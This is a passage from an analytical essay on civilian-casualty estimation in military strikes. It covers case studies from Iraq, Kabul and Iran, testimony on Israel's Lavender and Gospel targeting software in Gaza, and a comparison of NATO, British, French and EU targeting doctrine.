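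Isler wrote that the approving officer "could not have predicted" that civilians were there. Iraqi soldiers had watched the house for three days without seeing anyone enter. But Isler also reported that surveillance aircraft and Iraqi troops had watched Islamic State fighters force families out of their homes nearby. A well-known neighbour had invited these families into his house. Anyone who asked where they had gone would have had reason to suspect that they were in the larger houses still standing.

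The lack of sightings was also weak evidence that the house was empty. Fighters had knocked holes through the walls between buildings so they could move unseen. If observers could miss fighters carrying weapons from house to house, they could also miss families. The explosives in that house were harder to foresee, although Islamic State had been placing bombs throughout the district.

In the part of his summary on proportionality, Isler says that the officer chose a weapon that balanced the need to stop the snipers against potential harm to civilians and buildings. He describes the military advantage in some detail, saying that the snipers would have caused unacceptable Iraqi losses and delayed the capture of the sector. For the expected harm, he gives only the share of the building that the bomb would have damaged. His account is mainly about precautions. He does not say how many civilian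 casualties the officer would have accepted to kill two snipers, probably because he thought the question did not arise.

If the staff had known about the hundred people downstairs, they would have had to consider proportionality even without the hidden explosives. A bomb on the floor above might have killed only a few of those people, but the troops would have had a strong reason to try something else first, such as smoke or a much smaller weapon.

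The death toll is still disputed. A summary by Airwars (2022), which the military copied into its own file, cites reports of 230 to 520 deaths. The Iraqi military put the toll at 61 and blamed Islamic State, while Iraqi rescue workers reported at least 137 bodies. Isler counted 105 dead and 36 missing. The total of 141 is close to the rescue workers' count, so many of the missing had probably died. Gibbons-Neff, in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul*, noted that Isler's finding also conflicted with what the coalition's top officer had suggested at a briefing eleven days after the strike. Isler's conclusion that nobody was at fault should be treated with caution because he reported to a commander in the same coalition, though that doesn't account for the crater or the residues.

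The bomb was one of 81 weapons the coalition used that day to support the Iraqi troops, an average of one every 18 minutes. At that pace, a report that no civilians had been seen could easily reach the approving officer as a report that no civilians were present.

### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family courtyard. The people running the strike believed the driver was preparing another attack and that no civilians were close enough to be hurt. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

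Drones had followed Ahmadi's white Corolla for about eight hours. Analysts had intelligence that Islamic State might use such a car, and they interpreted his stops and passengers accordingly. They mistook water containers in the car for explosives. The military initially defended the strike by citing a second explosion as proof of a bomb, but admitted its mistake after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements that day.

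Lieutenant General Sami Said, the air force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, but he thought someone watching in real time could easily have missed it. He recommended, among other things, having people in the strike cell challenge its assumptions.

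Longer observation does not correct this kind of error if ordinary behaviour looks suspicious. White Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul. Suppose nine in ten bombers would make stops and load containers as Ahmadi did, and one in twenty innocent drivers would too. If one white Corolla in a hundred belonged to a bomber, the chance that a driver who behaved this way was a bomber would be only about 15 percent. If it were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 2 percent. An analyst learns little from behaviour that aid workers and bombers have in common, even though eight hours of video of it can feel like confirmation.

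A commander could therefore have asked what the analysts would expect to see if the driver were innocent. The casualty estimate could not have prompted that question, since it takes the target as given. The error also meant the strike had no military advantage, so no level of civilian harm could have been justified, however carefully the staff had counted the neighbours.

The staff believed the car was full of explosives. If it had been, hitting it in a walled courtyard in a crowded neighbourhood might have set off a much larger blast than the missile's. As at Hawija, the supposed explosives were the reason for the attack and should also have raised the expected harm. Officers who thought a bomber was about to drive to the airport could still have decided to strike, but they would have had to consider the harm from the explosives as well as from the missile.

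### Minab

On the morning of Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile struck a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Saturday is a school day in Iran. Over the following days, Iranian officials raised the toll to between about 165 and 175 dead, most of them children. These figures came from a government at war, and outsiders had little chance to check them.

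President Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told the newspaper that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a fence had separated the two for years. At that stage, the public knew of the findings only through unnamed officials.

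If the account is right, the estimate could have been accurate for the target as recorded and still have left out everyone in the school. Analysts do not count people in a military building as civilians, so an old database entry that described the school as part of the base would have led them to leave the children out.

The reports did not establish whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, someone overlooked the entry or the system failed to match it to the coordinates. If it was not, the list had the same gap as the target file, and checking one against the other would not have revealed the error. A recent satellite image might have shown a playground or a separate entrance, but only to an analyst looking for signs that the building's use had changed. The American rule requires a warning to the commander if no imagery is less than 90 days old, which would not have helped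 if the staff had a recent image but an outdated label for the building.

The use of the Maven Smart System in the same campaign raised questions about whether AI had contributed. The reported error is not enough to determine this, since software could have repeated the old entry, ranked the target highly because of it, or had nothing to do with the strike. Investigators could establish which of these happened only from a log of the tools used on this target. A program that compared each entry with current images and local maps might have found the school.

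A commander could have caught the error by asking when someone had last checked what each building was used for. With more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, nobody could have asked this about every building during the strikes. But a fixed base is a planned target, so staff could have rechecked it before the war began.

### The American casualty files

In December 2021 The New York Times published more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The journalist Azmat Khan, who had earlier surveyed bomb sites in Iraq with Anand Gopal, had obtained them through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. Staff repeatedly mistook civilians for fighters, failed to see people inside buildings, relied on short or unclear video and interpreted ambiguous behaviour as hostile.

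CENTCOM's *CIVCAS Credibility Assessment Report* (2022) shows how little evidence an assessor might use. It concerns a February 2017 strike on a store of homemade explosives, which was treated as a dynamic target. The assessor found "no evidence on the face of the strike records" that the strike had killed or injured civilians. The attachments were a chat log, the target package and the collateral damage graphic, with three videos available on request. All of these came from the people who planned or carried out the strike, so they would not include civilians whom those people had failed to notice.

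Each file began with an allegation, so the files cannot be used to calculate how often an estimate of zero was wrong. But the cutoff in this campaign was generally zero until the end of 2016. If staff followed that rule, most of the strikes that killed civilians in those years must have had an estimate of zero or no formal estimate. An estimate of zero was then mainly a condition of approval, so planners had a strong reason to look for a version of the attack that met it.

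### How many errors are misidentifications?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, and McNeal attributed 70 percent of the cases in his data to this cause. Khan's figures are much lower. Military files cited misidentification in only about 4 percent of the cases where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, though these accounted for nearly a third of the casualties.

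Differences in definitions must explain some of the gap. A family in a house that staff believed to be empty could count as a misidentified target or as unseen bystanders, depending on whether fighters were there too. Evidence also matters, because the military can learn that it attacked the wrong man only if somebody finds out who he was. Khan spoke to survivors, so she could find mistakes that the military's assessors had missed.

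The Kabul strike fits the manual's remark, and the Minab strike does too if the preliminary finding holds. The Hawija and Mosul al-Jadida strikes do not, because the factory and the snipers were real. The staff who planned the Hawija strike left a danger they knew about out of their estimate, and those who planned the Mosul strike did not know who was in the house.

A smaller group of cases is useful because nobody chose them for being famous. By 2018 Dutch prosecutors had examined four Dutch air strikes in Iraq, which the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija lists:

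- Stored explosives devastated the area around the factory in Hawija.
- A supposed Islamic State headquarters in Mosul turned out to be a home.
- A passing car drove into the blast area of a bomb.
- A badly adjusted targeting device sent a bomb into an empty building next to the target.

The second case was a misidentification. The other three involved a secondary explosion, an unexpected passer-by and a delivery error, all of which the American method leaves out of the estimate. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest why inquiries so often find the estimate sound. The staff may have done the calculation correctly in every case, since it did not include the causes of the deaths.

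The attack on the home in Mosul also shows how easily a mistake can go unrecorded. The Dutch report after the strike listed the collateral damage as "none". The coalition opened an inquiry partly because Zareena Grewal, a Yale professor, wrote in The New York Times that the bombs had killed four of her husband's relatives.

The manual's remark is reasonable as a warning to check the target first, but misleading if commanders conclude from it that an estimate is reliable whenever the target is genuine. A more accurate estimate of the blast radius would not have prevented the deaths in any of the four main cases.

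### What inquiries miss

Investigations that begin with a death leave out the errors that commanders catch in time. Suppose 100 strikes have serious errors in their estimates, and commanders catch 80 of them by asking good questions. Investigators will see only the other 20, which would wrongly suggest that commanders never question the estimates.

The Dutch commission found evidence of a few proposed strikes that were refused or dropped. A Dutch officer recalled that the Netherlands, after consulting The Hague, turned down a proposed attack on a chlorine plant with a "CDE 5 High" result. A report from May 2015 mentions another mission the Dutch refused because new video showed civilians near the target. The coalition's own boards dropped several planned strikes because of the risk to civilians. These examples are public only because the commission searched the archives after a disaster.

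The Dutch officers' refusals to attack the chlorine plant and the target in the video are also limited evidence that commanders weigh harm against advantage. Their cutoff was zero expected civilian casualties, so they could have refused without considering how much either target mattered. The change of time at Hawija is better evidence of their judgment, because they already had an estimate that allowed the attack and still asked for a safer hour. If the factory had contained fewer explosives, that decision might have saved several lives, and no one would have investigated it.

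## Testimony and official accounts of Israeli practice

The Dutch commission on Hawija had to search archives for signs that anyone had questioned an estimate, while the Israeli commission that reviewed the killing of Salah Shehadeh could interview the senior officials who had made the decision. Most of the testimony about the war in Gaza since October 2023 comes from intelligence officers. They say that software and fixed limits replaced much of the discussion that used to precede a strike, but the army denies this.

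### The bomb on Shehadeh's house

On 22 July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-ton bomb on a house in Gaza City where Salah Shehadeh, the head of Hamas's military wing, was staying. The bomb killed Shehadeh and another Hamas member, along with Shehadeh's wife, his 15-year-old daughter and 13 other civilians. After a petition to the Supreme Court, the government agreed to appoint a commission of inquiry, which the retired Supreme Court justice Tova Strasberg-Cohen eventually chaired. The Israeli government's *Salah Shehadeh-Special Investigatory Commission* summarises the commission's findings.

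The commission found that officials had considered other weapons and methods, and had twice called off the strike because Shehadeh's daughter was in the house. They expected the strike to harm some civilians and thought this harm proportionate. But most of the civilians died in a garage and some huts next to the house, and officials had poor information about these buildings. The security agency had spent a long time tracking Shehadeh but only a few days finding out who lived around him, and it feared that a closer look would expose the operation.

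The commission judged the harm disproportionate in hindsight. Most of the senior officials said they would not have gone ahead if they had foreseen it. The commission blamed faulty intelligence, but also found that officials had put too much weight on killing Shehadeh and too little on the risk to his neighbours. Officials knew a great deal about the target and little about the people next door. Critics of calculation usually fear the opposite error, that commanders will give too much weight to a precise casualty figure and too little to a vague military advantage.

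Some of the recommendations would make deliberation easier to check. The commission called for a transcript of every discussion that led to a decision on a targeted killing. It also recommended that the security agency highlight missing information and that political leaders be told about serious disagreements among senior officials. The deputy heads of both the agency and the military had voiced objections or doubts about the Shehadeh strike.

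The commission cleared everyone of criminal suspicion and recommended no disciplinary action. Friedman reports in *'Deaths in 2002 Shehadeh killing came from faulty intel'* that the Israeli protest group Yesh Gvul called the report a whitewash. The victims' representatives had refused to appear, so the commission's account of the deliberations comes largely from people who took part in them.

### The 2006 ruling

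In December 2006, Israel's Supreme Court refused to declare targeted killing always lawful or always unlawful, and required the army to judge each case on its own facts. The army must have well-founded information that the person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and must arrest him instead if it can. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage, and the army must hold an independent inquiry afterwards.

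The judges illustrated proportionality with a sniper who fires at soldiers or civilians from his porch. Soldiers may shoot him even if a neighbour is hurt, but bombing the building from the air and harming scores of residents and passers-by would be disproportionate. They did not set a number of casualties at which an attack becomes disproportionate. The average of 3.14 deaths from Daniel Reisner's exercise could not replace the judgment the court required, and neither could a standing limit if officers treated every number below it as acceptable.

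### Who spoke about Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 240 hostage. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. The fullest insider accounts of that bombing come from three investigations.

The first, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023. The magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call, interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom described earlier wars rather than this one. They said a system called Gospel, which the army had publicly acknowledged, recommended buildings to attack, including the homes of suspected militants.

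The same journalists published an investigation in April 2024 of Lavender, a program that rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces it. The sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the current war and worked directly with AI for choosing targets.

The New York Times published the third investigation in December 2024. According to Nukta, a news site, the newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped select targets. Nearly all the sources in the three investigations are anonymous, so some people may have spoken to more than one publication. Agreement between the accounts is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the sources were known to be different people.

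### The reported limits

| Target | Civilian deaths officers could reportedly accept | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ranking militant, before the war | None | Two of the six Lavender officers |
| Low-ranking militant, first weeks of the war | 15 or 20 | Two of the six Lavender officers |
| A wide range of military targets, from the start of the war | Up to 20, on the authority of mid-ranking officers | The New York Times |
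| Any target, when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5" | Up to 5 | One of the seven Gospel sources |
| Battalion or brigade commander | More than 100, on several occasions | The Lavender officers, number not given |
| Targets that needed approval from the high command | As many as 100, on a few occasions | The New York Times |
| One top Hamas commander | Hundreds | The Gospel sources, number not given |

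The figures of 5 and 20 don't necessarily conflict, because directives changed during the war. The Times reported that in November 2023 the army halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

One source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less". Another source, a security official who had worked on earlier operations, said that in his time a house marked five would get approval only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there.

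This account describes commanders refusing strikes with low estimates because the targets mattered too little. Craig Jones's interviews with American and Israeli officers included no such description. The account comes from one anonymous official, and the commanders may have been following a rule about rank instead of weighing each case, but even a rule about rank partly accounts for military advantage. According to the first source, the later directive let officers attack a house with five expected deaths regardless of who lived there.

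The army also had a daily limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger, but the Times found that the army removed it, according to Country News. A daily limit is one way to make somebody look at the combined harm from strikes that are each small enough to approve. Without one, every mid-ranking officer with the authority could approve a strike with twenty expected deaths.

The Forward describes a case from the Times in which the army attacked the same man twice under different rules. In 2014 the army gave a warning to protect civilians before trying to kill him, a senior commander of Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. He escaped. In 2023 it gave no warning, and the strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The army had a reason to omit the warning, since the first one had allowed him to escape, but the difference between the two attacks can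 be explained without any new software.

### From a discussion to twenty seconds

Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* cites officers who told the Guardian that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. The army used this process for a few dozen senior operatives. After 7 October, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be attacked at home. It had not routinely kept track of junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

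The Lavender officers said the program rated nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by comparing them with known militants, using information such as their phone contacts and how often they changed address. Four of the officers said it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. At first, staff checked its selections. About two weeks into the war, they examined a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

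A senior officer identified as B. said that from then on he checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to the target's voice. Each check took about 20 seconds, and he did dozens a day. Sixty checks would take 20 minutes at that speed, or five hours of a shift at five minutes each. B. may have had other duties, but his figures suggest that the checks were short more because of the army's instructions than because of a lack of time.

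A 10 percent error rate affects proportionality as well as distinction. Suppose officers bomb 100 homes, each with 15 expected civilian deaths. If ten of the targeted men are not militants, the army accepts 1,500 expected deaths for at most 90 militants, and the ten men are themselves civilians whom the estimates did not count. If one in five of the men is also out when the bomb falls, only 72 militants die, with about 21 expected bystander deaths for each. Officers said that on several occasions a home was bombed while the target was out, because nobody had checked at the time of the strike. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor of an apartment building where an attack killed 40 people on 10 October 2023, but that he had not been there.

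The error rate probably also varied. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the rating required to make someone a target. People with lower ratings resemble known militants less closely, so the 90 percent accuracy found in the original sample would not apply to them.

The value of the target did influence one decision, the choice of bomb. The officers said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one told the journalists. The army therefore spent less on sparing the people around a target when he was less important. Under the proportionality rule, however, a less important target justifies less civilian harm, so commanders should have used a more careful method against a junior militant or not attacked him.

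Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical process more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument for using software to choose names when many soldiers are grieving, but it does not cover the limit of 15 or 20 deaths. B.'s colleagues did not say that a program had chosen that limit, which commanders set during the same days of grief.

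B. said that after he had checked a man, permission to bomb him still depended on "an examination of collateral damage". The casualty estimate was therefore the last safeguard for the family in the house, and possibly the only step at which anyone considered them.

### Counting the people in a house

Five of the Gospel sources said that the target file for a private home stated how many civilians an attack would probably kill. One said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." But a few months later, the Lavender officers said that automated software had miscounted the civilians in each household. Both accounts could be true, because the files may have given an exact number for every home even if many of those numbers were wrong.

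Analysts reportedly lowered the pre-war population figure for a building in line with the drop in phone activity across the neighbourhood. According to Daily Sabah, the Times said the army often relied on a "crude statistical model".

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined data that the Israeli military had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, along with information on people's movements and the number of attacks. The population figures matched census data about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army used the data for, but it resembled a system that officers had shown journalists in October 2023. That system tracked more than a million phones, and officers said it helped determine what the army could do in each area and with which weapons.

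Gaza had about 2.3 million people, or an average of some 3,700 per block. In a hypothetical block, 3,000 people live in 200 houses, or 15 per house. If phone activity there falls by 80 percent, the model's estimate falls to 600 people, or three for each house.

Suppose the total of 600 is correct, but 150 of the houses are empty and the other 50 hold 12 people each, because people who stay behind in a war tend to move in together. The model's estimate of three people per house is then wrong for every house on the block, even though its total is right. An officer who bombs an occupied house expects three deaths, but the bomb may kill 12.

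The army did not pick houses at random, so these errors would not cancel out. The Lavender officers described another program, "Where's Daddy?", which tracked suspects through their phones and alerted the army when they reached their family homes. Other people are usually in the house when a man comes home at night. The alert should have raised the estimate for that house well above the average for the block, but an estimate based on the block alone would stay at three.

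Phone data may also undercount the people in the block. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and that bombing had damaged the phone network. If half the people who stayed could not charge their phones, the block would contain 1,200 people instead of 600. Each occupied house would then hold 24 people, but the file would still show three. If the limit were twenty, a strike that should have gone to a more senior officer would appear to be well within it.

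A second kind of error affected apartment towers and public buildings. The army called these "power targets", and they made up half of the 2,687 targets it struck in the first five days. People who had prepared such targets in earlier wars told +972 Magazine that they hadn't worried about civilian deaths, because the army would empty the building first. Staff would telephone the residents, fire warning missiles and watch by drone as people left, which took two or three hours. One said the number of expected deaths "would always be zero".

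That zero depended on the evacuation. Early in the war, the air force's chief of staff said that the army no longer fired warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". The magazine found that the army had bombed at least two residential towers without warning. Nobody outside the army knows whether staff recalculated the estimates for those buildings.

The sources also questioned the military advantage of these attacks. Three who had worked on them said the attacks were meant to pressure civilians into turning against Hamas. One said there would always be a floor with some link to a militant group, but that its value did not justify bringing down the building. If he is right, an estimate of zero deaths made it easy to overlook the destruction of dozens of homes, which the proportionality rule also covers.

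### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered the Guardian's questions about Lavender in a written statement. The IDF said that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians, and that Israeli forces attack only military targets and follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people whom officers may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition of a target.

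The army says its proportionality procedures require an individual assessment of the expected advantage and harm for every target. It says these assessments "are not made categorically", which amounts to denying that it applies a fixed ratio. According to the army, staff use several methods to estimate the harm as accurately as circumstances allow, commanders decide on the information they have before the strike, and it does not attack when it expects excessive harm.

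The army also says in the statement that staff choose a munition after considering the building, its surroundings and the people nearby. It says that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that onboard systems calculate an accurate release point for them, and that most of its munitions are guided. It says it examines exceptional incidents, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

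The accounts conflict most sharply over what Lavender does. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology, and treats the presentation as evidence against the army's description of Lavender as a database. A tool that ranks the population by suspicion is more than a database, even if a human sets the rating at which somebody becomes a target.

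The two sides partly agree about the analysts' checks. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, calls their accounts "at least partially consonant", since both put a human between the software and the strike. Both could be true if a directive requires an independent examination and a tired officer spends 20 seconds on it. But the two sides contradict each other about the orders themselves, since the Lavender officers say that the army dropped the requirement for junior targets and the army says it did not.

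Another question in the commentary is whether anyone vetted a target again before it reached the strike team. The officers who spoke mostly produced targets, so they may not have seen what a commander or lawyer later did with the file. A second review would reconcile much of their testimony with the army's statement. Some of the Times's interviewees were presumably closer to the final decision, but their account of a standing authority for up to twenty deaths does not suggest that any later review was demanding.

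An army could forbid mid-ranking officers to exceed twenty deaths and still require them to judge every strike below that number. The statement describes individual assessments but does not mention fixed limits. When the Times asked, the army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement and said that its methods had remained lawful. Both sides therefore agree that the rules changed, but they dispute whether officers weighed proportionality at all in strikes below the limits.

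*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the systems. It interprets the evidence as showing that the army used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

### How American officers compared the two armies

For her book on Project Maven, Katrina Manson interviewed American officers who had studied the Israeli approach. They told her that Israel had not broken the law, but they thought it had moved much closer to automatic processes than the United States ever had, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026). Manson adds that the Israeli army was ready to accept more casualties for a middle-ranking target than American military tradition allows.

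The available figures support her. Peter Gersten recalled American cutoffs of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. The Lavender officers reported limits of 15 or 20 for a junior militant. The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because the American estimate counts injuries as well as deaths, while the Israeli limits reportedly concerned deaths.

The officers' legal opinion deserves less weight than their comparison. Nobody can tell from an army's general approach whether four or twenty deaths were excessive in a strike on a particular man, and allied officers have reasons to avoid accusing each other of crimes. Manson attributes the gap between the two armies to policy as much as technology, and she and a former chief of Project Maven both regard policy and technology as closely linked.

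### Software, limits or the number of targets

The order of events suggests that commanders' decisions came first. The Israeli army had used a tool like Lavender in 2021, and the AI-based target centre behind Gospel was producing 100 new targets a day in that year's war. But the official who worked on earlier operations said the army had not regularly marked junior members' homes for bombing. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* reports that the new limit of twenty deaths came within hours of the attack on 7 October 2023. Officers began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks later.

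The number of targets also rose, but the comparison with earlier wars may be surprising. +972 Magazine reports the army's totals, from which daily rates can be calculated.

| Operation | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

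The army attacked more targets per day in 2012, before it had these systems, than in 2021, when it had them. But intelligence sources said that the air force had run out of targets with any military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it did not run out, and by mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Running out of worthwhile targets used to end or slow a bombing campaign. Software removed that limit, although the army says that Gospel also reduces civilian casualties.

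A rough calculation from death tolls suggests that the increase in targets contributed more to the higher death rate than the increase in deaths per target. United Nations investigators counted 2,251 Palestinians killed in the 51 days of fighting in 2014, or about 44 a day. By 11 November 2023 the death toll had reached 11,078, or about 308 a day, seven times the earlier rate. Targets per day had risen about fourfold, while deaths per target had nearly doubled, from about 0.4 to 0.74.

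The calculation has serious limits. The death total includes fighters and people killed by ground forces, and the target total mixes crowded homes with empty towers and rocket launchers. An average below one death per target also doesn't rule out many very deadly strikes. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

More importantly, the limits affected the number of targets. A junior militant's family home is almost never a target at night if officers may not kill any civilians to reach him, but nearly every such home becomes one if they may kill twenty. The higher limit made tens of thousands of homes eligible, and only software could find them quickly enough for officers to use that limit. Neither the higher limit nor the software would have had the same effect alone, but the homes were eligible only because of the order.

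The army can argue that the limits rose because the military advantage was greater. According to Just Security, Israeli officials told The New York Times anonymously that the army was now hitting targets it would not have thought worth the risk to civilians in smaller conflicts. Killing an ordinary fighter may contribute more in a war to destroy Hamas than it would in a week of rocket fire. On this argument, whoever set the limit would have genuinely weighed civilian harm against military advantage, but only once, when setting it.

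The testimony gives reasons to doubt that commanders weighed proportionality thoroughly. One officer was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill an unimportant foot soldier, and called these men "garbage targets". B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. A member of the target centre said the staff felt they were judged by how many targets they produced, which would have given them little reason to report that a target was not worth twenty lives.

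If the army kept the kind of records the Shehadeh commission recommended, an investigator could settle the matter by looking for strikes that an officer refused because the targeted man was unimportant, even though the estimate was below twenty civilian deaths. According to the official who worked on earlier operations, such refusals were once normal when the estimate for a house was five.

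## Published doctrine of NATO, Britain, France and the European Union

The Israeli army answered its officers' testimony by describing its procedures. NATO, France and the European Union have published theirs in detail, and Britain has released part of its own. These documents are evidence of what governments told their forces to do, but not of whether the forces complied.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) is the alliance's current guidance to commanders and their staffs. The French publication, from CICDE, dates from 2014. The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) is the EU's equivalent and has an annex on how to estimate the damage.

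Britain's targeting policy, JSP 900, is harder to study. The campaigner Ceri Gibbons requested the 2015 edition under freedom of information law. According to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2020), the Ministry of Defence first withheld the whole document, then released a redacted copy. The barristers Paines and Blake (2021), one of whom represented the ministry, report that it argued further disclosure would prejudice military capability. Gibbons lost his appeal to the First-tier Tribunal (*Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor*, 2024).

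The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026) gives a more recent account of British practice. It summarises a study by an independent consultant.

| | NATO | Britain | France | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The American one, unless the targeting directive for an operation names another | The American one, with national restrictions | Five levels, compatible with the American method | Five levels, partly based on a NATO text of 2011 |
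| Who may approve | Commanders, within limits set by the member governments | Not stated in the 2026 summary | A more senior officer at each higher level | An authority named in the operation plan for each level |
| Casualty threshold | No general figure, but each plan includes a threshold for notification | No figure in the 2026 summary | No figure, but the Defence Staff sets a percentage risk | No figure |
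| Lawyer | Advises from the start and reviews targets | Must be involved in decisions | No stated role in individual strikes | Takes part at "every appropriate level" |
| Judgment | The estimate must not replace the commander's judgment | Estimates should err on the side of caution | The estimate neither authorises nor prohibits a strike | The estimate supports the proportionality test |

### One method, unequal access

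The NATO, British, French and EU versions all derive from the American method or closely follow it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let their regional commands give the instruction on the method to foreign governments for joint operations, but those governments may not pass it on. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* replaced the terms "planned" and "immediate" targeting with "deliberate" and "dynamic" to match allied usage.

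Allies share an estimation method, but not all of them have the means to check its results. NATO has no estimation tools of its own and depends on its members for them. Typically only the countries that use a weapon hold the technical data on it, and some allies may have no access to the computer models. An officer from a small air force may therefore know all five levels of the method thoroughly and still have to accept another country's estimate.

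The European texts fill some of the gaps in the American method. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders only to bear secondary explosions in mind, but the European External Action Service says secondary effects "need to be analysed". That instruction would have been useful at Hawija. For a strike on a power station that supplies a hospital, CICDE asks planners to make a particular effort to estimate the consequences for civilians, but does not explain how.

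The French also count some voluntary human shields whom American analysts leave out. CICDE excludes those who take a direct part in the fighting, but not civilians who merely gather somewhere to discourage an attack. If twenty villagers chose to stand on a bridge in protest, a French analyst might count them all, while an American analyst might not count any of them.

### Does the French method restrict anyone?

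CICDE calls its method a tool for supporting decisions rather than a restriction, and says the estimate "does not authorize or prohibit the delivery of fire". This wording is more neutral than the American statement, repeated in the EU annex, that a low result "supports engagement of the desired target".

The French method is still restrictive in practice. Each level has criteria and a designated rank of decision-maker. If a planned strike fails any criterion at levels 1 to 4, nobody may approve it at that level, and staff must move to the next, where a more senior officer decides. Suppose a French officer with authority up to level 3 finds an enemy mortar beside a farmhouse, and every available weapon would endanger the family inside. He has to order a level 4 analysis and reach his superior, and the method will have prevented the strike if the mortar crew drives away in the meantime.

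CICDE also warns that failure to follow the procedure could expose the responsible authority to "severe military and/or criminal penalties", so an officer who reads this will probably regard the method as mandatory.

CICDE is right in the narrower sense that no result rules out a strike altogether. A sufficiently senior officer can approve a strike at level 5 even when the estimate predicts civilian casualties. The method restricts which officer may decide and leaves that officer free to weigh the harm against the advantage, but his rank does not ensure that he does so.

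The level of risk is also a policy choice. The French Defence Staff decides what risk to civilians is acceptable at levels 1 to 4 in each theatre, and CICDE gives 0.1, 1 and 10 percent as examples. If fifty people stood exactly at the permitted distance from the target, a strike that met the criteria would be expected to harm an average of five of them at 10 percent, 0.5 at 1 percent and 0.05 at 0.1 percent.

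### What the texts say about judgment

NATO is clearest on whether the calculation can replace judgment, describing the method as "intended to aid and not replace the judgement of the commander". It adds that the commander must decide for each target whether the expected harm would be excessive, even when it is within approved levels of collateral damage.

Other parts of the same doctrine make this easier to neglect. Staff brief the commander on the choice of weapon only "if required", particularly when they cannot avoid collateral damage. Commanders also approve targets as a prioritised list, which could encourage them to think more about the targets' order than the harm from attacking each one. NATO does require formal records of decisions and legal advice, especially while staff are developing a target and when the commander decides. An investigator could use those records to check whether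 anyone discussed military advantage.

NATO uses the 2018 edition of the American method. The Pentagon dropped its casualty cutoff value that year, but NATO still requires its plans to include a notification threshold for casualty estimates. This threshold can be a reason to inform a superior, but according to a footnote, some countries treat such a figure as a limit they must stay within.

CICDE tells commanders that they may consider a higher risk to civilians when the military objective is "undeniable", and that a weak military advantage cannot justify significant loss. This guidance mostly restates the proportionality rule, but it reminds the reader that acceptable harm depends on the target.

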